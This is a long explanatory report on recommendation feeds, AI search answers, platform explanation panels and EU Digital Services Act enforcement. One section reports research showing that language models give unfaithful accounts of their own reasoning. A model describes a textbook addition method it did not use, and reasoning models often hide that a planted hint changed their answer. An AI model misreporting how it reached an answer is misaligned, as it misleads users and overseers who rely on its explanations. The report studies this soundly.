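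The comparison between the two columns has another weakness, because Google didn't show summaries at random. They appeared for 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types a full question may want a quick fact and have no need to click. Even so, the 38% drop in Agarwal and Sen's randomised trial is not far from the drop of nearly half in Pew's data, so the summaries probably caused much of the drop in Pew's data.

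Publishers' own traffic records show a decline too. Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. AI answers may be only one of the causes.

Two accounts of the *Digital News Report 2026* give different figures for how often people click through from chatbots to the original news source. GIJN reports that 42% of chatbot users always or often do, while The Decoder reports that only 4% of people regularly do. These self-reported figures could both be right, since 10% of respondents used chatbots for news and 42% of 10% is about 4%.

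These numbers matter because companies rely on the links to defend their answers. According to The Decoder, Google has argued in a legal dispute that users can check an AI Overview's sources for themselves. Few do, but click records don't show why. A reader may see a hospital's name beside the answer and reasonably decide there is no need to click.

### Why companies say so little

A ranking system is expensive to build, and a competitor that knew how it worked could copy the best parts. This is a strong reason to keep the trained models private, but a much weaker reason not to tell users why they saw a particular post. A competitor would learn little from hearing that one user was shown a post because they had replied to similar ones. X has also twice published parts of its ranking system, so at least one company has decided it can disclose a lot.

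The concern that explanations would help spammers is stronger. Smirnov's small model, which rewrote search extracts so that an AI answer would cite them, succeeded only when it could see the competing extracts. A company that told every user exactly what it had selected and rejected would reveal that kind of information. Spammers could also open thousands of accounts and compare the explanations they received, so even short explanations might together reveal how the ranking works.

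But secrecy doesn't stop people from trying to game a ranking. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on teenagers who believed that Facebook favoured posts with commercial keywords and added product names to their own. Other users blocked new mothers because they wrongly thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures were appearing because they were popular. Professional spammers have the resources to test their guesses, which most ordinary users lack, so secrecy may leave the spammers better informed than everyone else. A company could reasonably withhold details of how it detects spam and still tell people which of their own actions affected their feed.

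Privacy limits what an honest explanation can contain, because a feed learns from other people's behaviour as well as the user's. Suppose someone follows only two colleagues and sees a post about coping with debt, with a note that people they follow spent a long time reading it. They could probably guess which colleague had read it. A company can avoid this by mentioning other people only in large groups, or by using only the user's own data. Privacy also doesn't prevent a company from showing users what it left out. The two-column display in the Illinois study, for example, contained only posts that participants could already have seen on their friends' pages.

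Companies may also worry about losing users or money. The Illinois participants who learned about the ranking were angry at first, and a company might expect some of them to leave. But when the researchers wrote to them two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with the feed as before, and knowing about the ranking had led them to use Facebook more actively. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from emails by a few dozen people about a feed that has since changed completely. Explanations also take time to read. In the trial by Bink and colleagues, participants' comments showed that they wanted a quick result, which conflicted with the way the chatbot answered with questions.

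The conflict of interest is more obvious with advertising. If a quarter of people think sponsored results come first because they are the most relevant, some of them presumably click for that reason, and the search engine could lose those clicks if it labelled ads more clearly. This explains why a company might stay vague, but it's a poor justification, because the income would depend on users' mistakes.

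### Three true reasons for one post

A company could also argue that there is no single reason to give. Facebook used close to 100,000 factors to choose posts when Eslami and colleagues wrote their paper, and nobody would read a list that long. Any short explanation has to leave out most of the factors, and those omissions can mislead people.

The problem remains even in the invented two-post feed, where post A beat post B by 0.35 to 0.30 because A was more likely to draw a reply. Each explanation in the table is true.

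| Why post A came first | What would have changed the order | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| The user has often replied to posts like A | A predicted chance of a reply of 0.01 instead of 0.02 | The user, by replying less |
| The company gives replies a weight of 10 | A weight of 5 | The company, or a regulator |
| No other candidate scored higher | A post C with a score of 0.40 | The user, by following other accounts, or the company, by gathering more varied candidates |

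A user who is told only about their past replies will conclude that the feed reflects their own behaviour and that they should change how they behave. This may be good advice, but it suits the company because it draws attention away from the weight the company gives to replies. A politician who is told only about that weight might want to regulate it, and would overlook the possibility that the software had gathered a poor set of posts before ranking them.

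A true statement can also fail to explain why a post was selected. The company could tell the user that A appeared because they tend to like such posts. But likes added only 0.10 to A's score and 0.20 to B's, so B would have won on likes alone. A won because replies added 0.15 more to its score than to B's, which more than offset B's lead on likes.

None of this justifies telling users nothing. An engineer with the scores can check all three explanations in the table by changing one number at a time and seeing whether the order changes. A company could therefore answer the user's actual question, such as "What can I do to see less of this?" or "What did you decide that put this here?", and give more than one reason when more than one is true. This would be much harder for a real feed with thousands of candidates, where many small changes could each alter the order.

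### Asking an assistant to explain itself

Users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, which they can't do with a feed. But the model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit the conversation so far. It has no stored record of how its parameters produced the earlier answer. If the user in the supplement example asked the assistant why it had made its claim, it would probably cite the health website because that is the most plausible reply, even though it had learned the claim from the press release.

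In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic compared a model's account of its reasoning with its internal processing. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining two calculations, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

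Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can be incomplete too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have seen that the hint influenced the answer. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

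Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test in which researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. One was Truth Search, which belongs to Donald Trump's social network Truth Social and runs on technology from the AI company Perplexity. Truth Search cited the same handful of conservative outlets for every question, often using articles that had little to do with the subject, but its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes. A user who assumed it based its answers on the cited articles would have expected the answers to lean right.

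In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that it had picked an option arbitrarily, and only because the researchers insisted that it choose. This may be true, or training may have encouraged the model to say it. Asking the same question many times would help to find out, since an arbitrary choice should vary.

A model's account is more useful when it concerns text in the model's input. Grok was able to disclose its instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump because it could copy the words from its input. An assistant can also quote a passage it has just retrieved. But a model that can repeat an instruction may not be able to tell how much the instruction affected a particular answer.

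The company can use its logs to detect a false explanation that attributes an answer to a page the model never opened. The logs don't record whether a page the model did open affected the answer, and a user who asks "why?" in a chat window gets only the model's own explanation.

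## What explanations and feed controls have done for users

Several companies attach short explanations to some of the ads, posts and videos they show. On Facebook, for example, users can click "Why am I seeing this?" beside an ad. Researchers have found many of these explanations incomplete and some false. EU law also lets users turn off personalisation on the largest platforms, though there is little public evidence of how many do.

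### What the panels contain

Facebook's ad panel dates from 2014. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) describes a version with two sections. "Advertiser choices" lists criteria the advertiser set, such as an age range or an interest. "Your activity", which Meta added in 2023, lists things the user did that influenced the choice of ad.

Instagram and X also offer explanations, and Google has a panel that explains the ads in its search results and on YouTube. TikTok began explaining individual videos in December 2022, according to Dazed. Users could open the explanation through a question mark icon and see reasons such as "This video is popular in your country".

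Even a complete and accurate list of the advertiser's choices would leave out much of the reason a user saw an ad. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) divides the process into three steps. Facebook infers what each user is interested in, an advertiser picks an audience, and an auction determines which of the competing ads each person sees. Facebook's explanation panel covered only the advertiser's step. In the invented two-post feed, this would be like explaining why post A was a candidate but not why it ranked above post B.

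### Buying ads to check the explanations

Andreou and colleagues tested the accuracy of Facebook's ad explanations by buying ads themselves, so that they would know the true reason each ad was shown. They asked 35 Facebook users, mostly colleagues and relatives, to install a browser extension that saved every ad and its explanation. They then targeted these users with ads for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one of the users, yielding 254 explanations to compare with the targeting they had chosen.

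Seventy-nine of the campaigns targeted people who had two or three particular attributes, but Facebook never named more than one as a definite reason for showing an ad. If the attributes were of the same type, it named the most common one. For example, when an ad targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned only video games.

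If the maker of the memory supplement aimed an ad at people interested in both "health" and "dementia", and more people had the first interest, the panel would mention only health. That explanation would be true, but it would leave out dementia, which the user would most want to know about. Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could hide its other targeting criteria by adding an attribute that nearly everyone has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device.

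Facebook also suggested reasons that the advertiser had not used. In 65 campaigns, the researchers set no location, but Facebook said in every explanation that the advertiser might want to reach people in the user's location. Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook presented location only as a possible reason.

One false explanation is enough to prove that Facebook's panel can't always be relied on, so the study's small group of users matters less than it would in a survey. But with so few users, the study can't show how often ordinary users were misled. Facebook has also changed the panel since then.

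### When software chooses the audience

Advertisers now often let Meta's software choose their audience, using what it learns from people's past purchases, browsing and reactions to ads. To study how this affects Facebook's explanations of why people see an ad, Castleman and Korolova collected 3,868 ads and their explanations from 201 people in early 2024. Some ads were for things available only in one area, such as a local event or clinic. For 67% of these, the explanation gave only generic criteria, such as being an adult in the United States.

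They suspect that automated targeting is the cause, although they couldn't tell which advertisers had used it. If they are right, the panel may be showing the advertiser's choices accurately and completely. An advertiser who asks for "adults in the United States" and lets the software find likely customers has made no other choice for the panel to show. The explanation is then true but useless, because Meta's software chose which of those adults saw the ad.

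Some of TikTok's explanations were false. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested them with automated accounts whose every action they knew. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. A person who comments often would probably have believed that explanation.

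These explanations have since disappeared, according to Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*.

### Do people open them, and do they learn anything?

None of these audits measured how often people open the panels on their own, because the researchers collected the explanations with software or paid people to do it. Figures for other optional tools suggest that few people may do so. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which examines company documents released in US lawsuits, reports that fewer than 2% of minors used many of the safety tools that Meta and TikTok offered, such as screen-time limits. These figures are a weak guide, though, because opening an explanation takes one or two clicks and doesn't interrupt anything the user enjoys.

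There is also little evidence about whether the panels improve understanding. In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people examples of explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants generally found them satisfactory, but many doubted that the companies fully disclose how their algorithms work. People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more favourably, and this knowledge made more difference than the platform.

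These ratings don't show that anyone understood their feed better. Someone could find "You commented on similar videos" clear and still form a false belief from it. Explanations could therefore make people more trusting without making them better informed, but this experiment didn't test that. In a better test, participants would predict something researchers can check, such as whether post A would still come first if they replied to fewer posts.

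Specific information can change what people do. In the experiments on biased search rankings, labels showing which candidate each result favoured led people to open more of the lower-ranked results. A panel that shows only a user's age and country doesn't give the user comparable information to act on.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, has applied in full since February 2024. Three of its articles deal with what users must be able to find out or change.

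| Article | Who must comply | Duty to users |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Online platforms | Label each ad, and give the main criteria used to select the person seeing it and any way to change them |
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain in the terms and conditions which criteria matter most in recommendations and why, and make any options for changing them easy to reach |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling |

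Article 26 also bans platforms from targeting ads by using sensitive data, such as people's health or political opinions, to profile them. Profiling means automatically using personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests.

The duty to explain is much stronger for ads than for ordinary posts. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that Article 26 covers individual ads, while Article 27 covers only how a recommender system works in general. The company behind the invented feed would have to disclose that predicted replies matter and why they count for more than likes, but it would not have to tell a user that replies had put post A above post B.

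Article 27 also doesn't oblige a platform to offer any choice of feed, as *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) explains. Only Article 38 does that. A feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological, since the platform could show everyone the same popular posts.

### Meta's feed choice in court

The DSA makes the largest platforms pay for a yearly independent audit. Solarova and colleagues read the first reports on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. Meta's auditors inspected Facebook and Instagram and concluded that users could easily reach the options for changing their feeds. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, but gave no figure for how much difference the settings made. TikTok's auditors said they lacked the evidence to tell whether its options had worked throughout the period.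 Companies generally got better results when their auditors acknowledged fewer limits to their own work, so the better results don't show that those companies had better controls.

A court later reached a very different conclusion about Meta, though Meta's apps may have changed in the meantime. In April 2025, the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) and three other organisations filed a complaint that Meta made its feed without profiling hard to find and stopped users from making it the default. One of them, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, then sued under an urgent procedure before the Dutch national elections that October.

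Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes a ruling of October 2, 2025, in which the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). When users had chosen a non-profiled feed, Facebook and Instagram switched them back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. The court reasoned that Meta could not treat this switch as the user's choice, because someone who opens another section has not asked for profiling. It also found that wearing users down by making them choose repeatedly violated the DSA's ban on manipulative design.

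The court gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to find and to keep it on once a Dutch user had chosen it. Meta said this would take six to twelve months. Bits of Freedom (2025) reported that an appeal court then postponed the deadline to December 31. Dutch voters therefore went to the polls without the change the urgent case had sought.

Meta introduced the new design on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users still had the old one in mid-March, which Meta attributed to technical problems. On March 10, the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta was contesting only procedural points, such as whether the case had been urgent. The case has since gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The order covers only the Netherlands, so it gives users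 elsewhere in the EU no right to the new design.

Fabbri noted in July 2026 that the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest companies, had not yet explained how platforms should design these options. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued advice in September. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) recommend that platforms present the options equally, respect the user's choice and avoid nudging anyone towards profiling. They also recommend that a company stop collecting and using personal data to profile a user while that user has the non-profiled option on. This goes further than the Amsterdam order, under which a company could keep a user's choice of feed permanently and still build the profile in the background.

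### How many people switch?

Surveys differ widely on how many people want a feed without profiling. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* surveyed 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US, and about 20% said they would opt out of personalised recommendations. People vs Big Tech, which campaigns against profiling, published *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off* (2024), based on a YouGov survey of 4,182 adults. The poll gave each country equal weight whatever its population, so 61% is not quite the share of all EU citizens. People may also want companies to turn profiling off for everyone but not get round to turning it off themselves.

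Both surveys measure what people say they want. The 2023 X experiment comes closer to measuring what people do, since about a quarter of its participants already used the chronological feed instead of the default. But the participants were frequent users in the US, and X offered the choice more openly than Meta did.

I have found no published count of how many people use the options that Article 38 requires.

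The Commission also seems to lack this information. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a feed without profiling. The Dutch case would be useful to study, because Meta could compare how many people stayed on the non-profiled feed before and after January 2026, both in the Netherlands and in neighbouring countries where the old design remained.

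A higher number would show that design affects whether people use their rights, but not that their opinions had changed. In the field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, switching off the ranked feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

### Do the buttons work?

Most people who dislike something in their feed want less of one subject, not an end to all personalisation, and platforms offer buttons for that. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with data from 22,722 volunteers. "Dislike" prevented only 12% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. Many participants felt that the buttons did nothing.

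TikTok's "Not interested" button did much better in a recent experiment. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) had automated accounts signal interest in a subject by searching for it and watching the videos to the end. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts, so that TikTok had the same information about all of them, and made the copies behave differently.

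In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped every video, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested" on every cooking video. The researchers report an 84% reduction from the button, measured against accounts that kept watching. Compared with skipping, which a real person tired of cooking videos would probably do anyway, the button cut them by about 70%. Each account pressed it roughly ten times.

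The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each of three subjects. Afterwards, some accounts went back to watching the videos they had rejected, while matching accounts kept rejecting them. The researchers counted a relapse if an account that had gone back to watching was then shown significantly more videos on the subject than its match.

| Subject | Share of feed after training | Share for an untrained account | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
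|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

When an account starts watching cooking videos again, it is reasonable for TikTok to show more of them, so their return doesn't mean that TikTok ignored the button. The same response is more worrying for sports betting, because someone trying to quit may watch a video in a weak moment without wanting that to count as a change of mind.

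Kaplan and colleagues warn that real people are less consistent than the test accounts in their study, which followed one interest and pressed the button without fail. TikTok puts the button inside the "Share" menu or behind a long press, so many users may never find it. Chapman and Steinberg report that 2.6 million people in the EU had set TikTok to filter out certain words or hashtags by March 2025. TikTok supplied that number but no evidence of how well the filters worked.

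The evidence on Meta's control for ads is less clear than Castleman and Korolova suggest. They asked a random group of participants to choose "See less" for ads about either parenting or weight control, found no significant reduction over about two weeks, and concluded that the control is ineffective. But in the parenting group, related ads rose from 13.0% to 19.1% among people who had not used the control and fell from 16.3% to 13.9% among those who had. In the weight control group, related ads rose for everyone, but less among people who had used the control. Each person supplied at most 22 ads, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also sent many participants to the websites of related advertisers, which may have weakened the control's effect.

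### What AI assistants explain

The nearest equivalents to these panels in AI assistants are source links, lists of stored memories and ad labels. Some assistants let users view and delete the memories stored from earlier chats. Source links and memory lists show what could have influenced an answer, but not what did. An ad label shows that someone paid, but not why this user got the ad.

The DSA's duties to explain may not fill these gaps. Articles 26 and 27 apply to online platforms, which the law defines as services that store material for their users and make it public. An assistant that writes a private answer for one person doesn't fit that definition well.

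Researchers could test assistants much as Andreou and colleagues tested Facebook, by controlling the true reason for an answer. They might store a memory that a user owns shares in the supplement's maker, then ask about the supplement a hundred times with that memory and a hundred times without it. If the two sets of answers differed, they would know the memory was the cause and could check whether the assistant mentioned it when asked to explain.

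## What disclosure to researchers and regulators has revealed

Researchers and regulators can use far more detail than would fit in a panel beside a post. Companies have published ranking code, yearly risk reports and archives of advertisements, and EU law lets researchers request internal data. These disclosures show how companies design their feeds and which risks they recognise, but as of late 2026 they have shown almost nothing about whether a feed or an AI answer changed anyone's opinions.

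### Published code

Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023, and X released new code for the For You feed in January 2026. Published code can show design choices, such as the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 release.

An outsider still can't use the code to work out why a particular person saw a particular post. In the invented two-post feed, the code would contain the scoring formula, but the 0.02 chance of a reply comes from a trained model and this user's history, which X couldn't publish without exposing private data. The result also depends on which posts were available then and on the current settings. Someone using the code with last month's reply weight of 10 would rank post A first, but if an engineer had since cut the weight to 5, the user would see post B first.

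Readers can't see political effects in the code either. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment a few months after the 2023 release and found that the ranked feed moved some opinions to the right. The formula adds up predicted likes and replies and has no term for party politics, so nobody could have inferred that result from reading it. Published code is more useful for checking narrow claims, such as that the software has a rule favouring a particular account, though readers still have to trust that X runs the code it published.

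### Risk reports and audits

The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the "systemic risks" of their services and reduce them. These risks include illegal content, harm to mental health and negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that child safety dominates the latest reports. They traced EU guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams through the 2026 filings of 12 services. The reports may still cover elections, which the law requires companies to consider.

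Many of the numbers in the reports are hard to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Without an estimate of how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled, readers can't tell whether the labelling works. Companies can also play down their own part in a risk they describe. X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But it mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though it is under investigation over images generated by its own assistant, Grok.

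*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok assessed the risk of repeated exposure to similar videos in its 2025 report. TikTok put this risk in a broad category with extended use and social comparison, and rated the category as a whole medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but TikTok doesn't specify in the report how much repetition is too much. To support the lower rating, it cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals aren't evidence of whether the software works, because the software deals with videos that don't break the rules.

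TikTok may have had better evidence. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review. According to that report, TikTok kept about 10% of users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how well the changes worked.

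Auditors sometimes reject a company's account, even though the company pays them. Pornhub refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused again after the first bad rating, which shows that a bad audit doesn't by itself make a company change.

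### Advertising archives

The DSA also requires the largest services to publish a searchable archive of their advertisements, including who paid for each one, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. Amazon won a court order delaying this duty, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned that order.

An archive could reveal, for instance, that a party had promised different things to different groups of voters. But if a candidate secretly pays an influencer, the video looks like an ordinary post and never enters the archive. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, suspect that such hidden payments helped candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. An archive also can't show whether an advertisement persuaded anyone. To test this on Facebook and Instagram, researchers ran an experiment in which they removed political advertisements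 from people's feeds.

### Access to data

Researchers had lost several of their best sources by the time EU law created a new one. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. X began charging high fees for bulk data. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe the data service TikTok offers researchers as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". Companies could withdraw such tools because they had offered them voluntarily.

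Article 40 of the DSA replaces these voluntary arrangements with two legal routes.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Public posts and their view counts | Records of how the company tests or moderates its feed |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers at a research organisation, after vetting |
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |

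Researchers have been able to apply for companies' internal data since the end of October 2025. They use an online portal and can start with the regulator in their own country, but that regulator gives only an opinion. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, usually makes the decision because most of the large companies have their EU base in Ireland. If it approves the application, it requests the data from the company, which can object that the request would expose trade secrets.

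Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied on the first day for data to study how paid influencers and livestreams had promoted candidates on TikTok in the Romanian election. They asked for public posts that are hard to get and for internal data such as reported content. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria, including data security and independence from commercial interests. The researchers couldn't prove that they worked at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They acknowledge making mistakes, and now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure that needs their university's lawyers and security staff.

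By May 19, 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for vetted access to platforms' internal data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not approved any (summarised in Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study AI Overviews, which seems to contradict Weller. But AlgorithmWatch describes only a request for data on how many people still visit websites after a search. On this evidence, no study had used internal data obtained through vetted access by September.

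Applicants also have to guess what to ask for. The companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies can interpret "data" narrowly as ready-made, anonymous statistics because the law never defines the term.

Researchers have asked for records of the companies' own tests of new features, which are probably the most valuable data. Companies regularly show different versions of a feed to different users, and Huszár and colleagues could measure amplification on Twitter only because the company had kept 1% of users on a chronological feed. Such tests usually measure clicks and viewing time, so researchers would still have to survey users to learn their opinions.

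### The decision against X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. It found that X's paid blue ticks misled people about which accounts X had verified, that X's advertising archive was inadequate, and that X had unlawfully restricted researchers' access to public data.

The decision is most detailed on research access. X had delayed reviews, tightly limited the amount of data, and blocked researchers from collecting public pages with their own software, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. It had also turned down applicants from outside the EU. The Commission concluded that a company can't use fees to restrict such research or refuse people merely because they aren't affiliated with an institution (Tech Policy Press, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access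 Under Article 40*).

X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan to correct this, and has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. According to a conference report on Snurblog, Bruns's website, X rejected about three quarters of the data requests it received, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The gap suggests that access depends heavily on which company a researcher asks, though the two may have received different kinds of request.

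The decision doesn't address whether X's ranking affects political opinions. It could make that question easier to study, if X changes its practice.

### TikTok's "For You" feed

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission challenged how TikTok's feed ranks videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who react to videos about sadness, isolation or body image receive more and more of them. The finding concerns mental health and body image, not political opinion. The Commission had opened a separate investigation into TikTok and election risks in December 2024, but its three preliminary findings against the company in 2026 concern addictive design, minors' accounts and rabbit holes.

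TikTok rejects the latest finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). It can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

Martin reports that Commission officials spent two and a half years developing test methods, obtained internal documents, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This fits the experience with X's code. Investigators learn more about what a feed does to people from what it shows them and from the company's own research than from the ranking formula.

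The Commission found that TikTok's software for breaking up runs of similar videos was ineffective and that the "Not interested" button stopped working after a while. The button did somewhat better in tests by Kaplan and colleagues, although rejected topics sometimes came back. Outsiders can't tell whether these results conflict, because the Commission keeps its methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

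The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time. If TikTok applied this to the whole feed, the change would affect political videos too. Judging by the tweets Milli and colleagues re-ranked, the feed could become less hostile but more one-sided.

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, criticises the slow pace of the European Commission's TikTok case in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). The Commission opened the case in February 2024 and had issued five preliminary findings but no final decision, while users remained exposed. A similar inquiry into Instagram, open since May 2024, had not produced even a preliminary finding on rabbit holes.

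### ChatGPT and AI Overviews

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to meet the extra duties, which include risk assessments, audits, access for researchers and, now that OpenAI is bringing advertising to Europe, an advertising archive.

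The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function each month, but ChatGPT often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled whether the rules cover those conversations. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. An answer about the memory supplement would clearly fall under the rules if ChatGPT searched the web first, but OpenAI could dispute that the rules apply if ChatGPT repeated the press release from its training.

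AI Overviews appear inside Google Search, which the EU had already designated under the DSA. German media groups complained to their national regulator in September 2025 that the overviews break the DSA (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). Most other legal pressure on the overviews comes from competition law and concerns publishers' traffic and payment, not readers' beliefs. For example, five French publisher groups added evidence to an EU competition inquiry in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

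The UK has gone furthest on this. In June 2026 its Competition and Markets Authority required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI summaries in search, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Publishers had complained that they couldn't opt out without also losing their place in ordinary results. In a response to the authority's consultation, Davies and Cohen describe further measures in the package to improve how the summaries credit their sources and to make search rankings fairer and more transparent.

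Crediting sources more clearly would help readers check claims, but the opt-out could make answers worse. If careful news organisations withdraw and promotional sites stay, Google's model will have less reliable pages to draw on.

### China and the United States

China regulated recommendation algorithms before the EU's law took effect. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies must tell users that an algorithm is choosing what they see, publish its basic principles, and offer a way to turn off personalised recommendations. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion must also register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit a self-assessment, but the public can read only a short description.

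The Chinese rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values, so the government can use the information it receives to steer public opinion as well as to protect users. The rules give outside researchers no right to data comparable to the one in Article 40.

The United States has no federal law like the DSA, and its constitution limits what such a law could require. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a company's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Researchers in the US therefore depend mostly on browser extensions, volunteers, lawsuits and companies' goodwill.

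The lack of data can also weaken a legal case. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta declined to give US publishers a way to keep their content out of Google's AI products, writing that "there can be no cure without evidence". Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that Agarwal and Sen's trial has since supplied that evidence, too late for the case. The trial used volunteers with a browser extension and needed no data from Google.

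### Speech and paperwork

Critics argue that disclosure requirements can burden speech. In 2024 a US appeals court blocked the part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that the state was forcing companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. This objection is much weaker against a duty to share view counts or test results, which are facts about a service.

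The DSA raises a different worry because it requires companies to reduce risks as well as report them. One of those risks, "negative effects on civic discourse", is vague, and a company that wants to avoid a fine might quietly push down lawful posts it expects officials to dislike. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee argued in 2025 that the law already pressures companies to suppress lawful speech, including speech by Americans.

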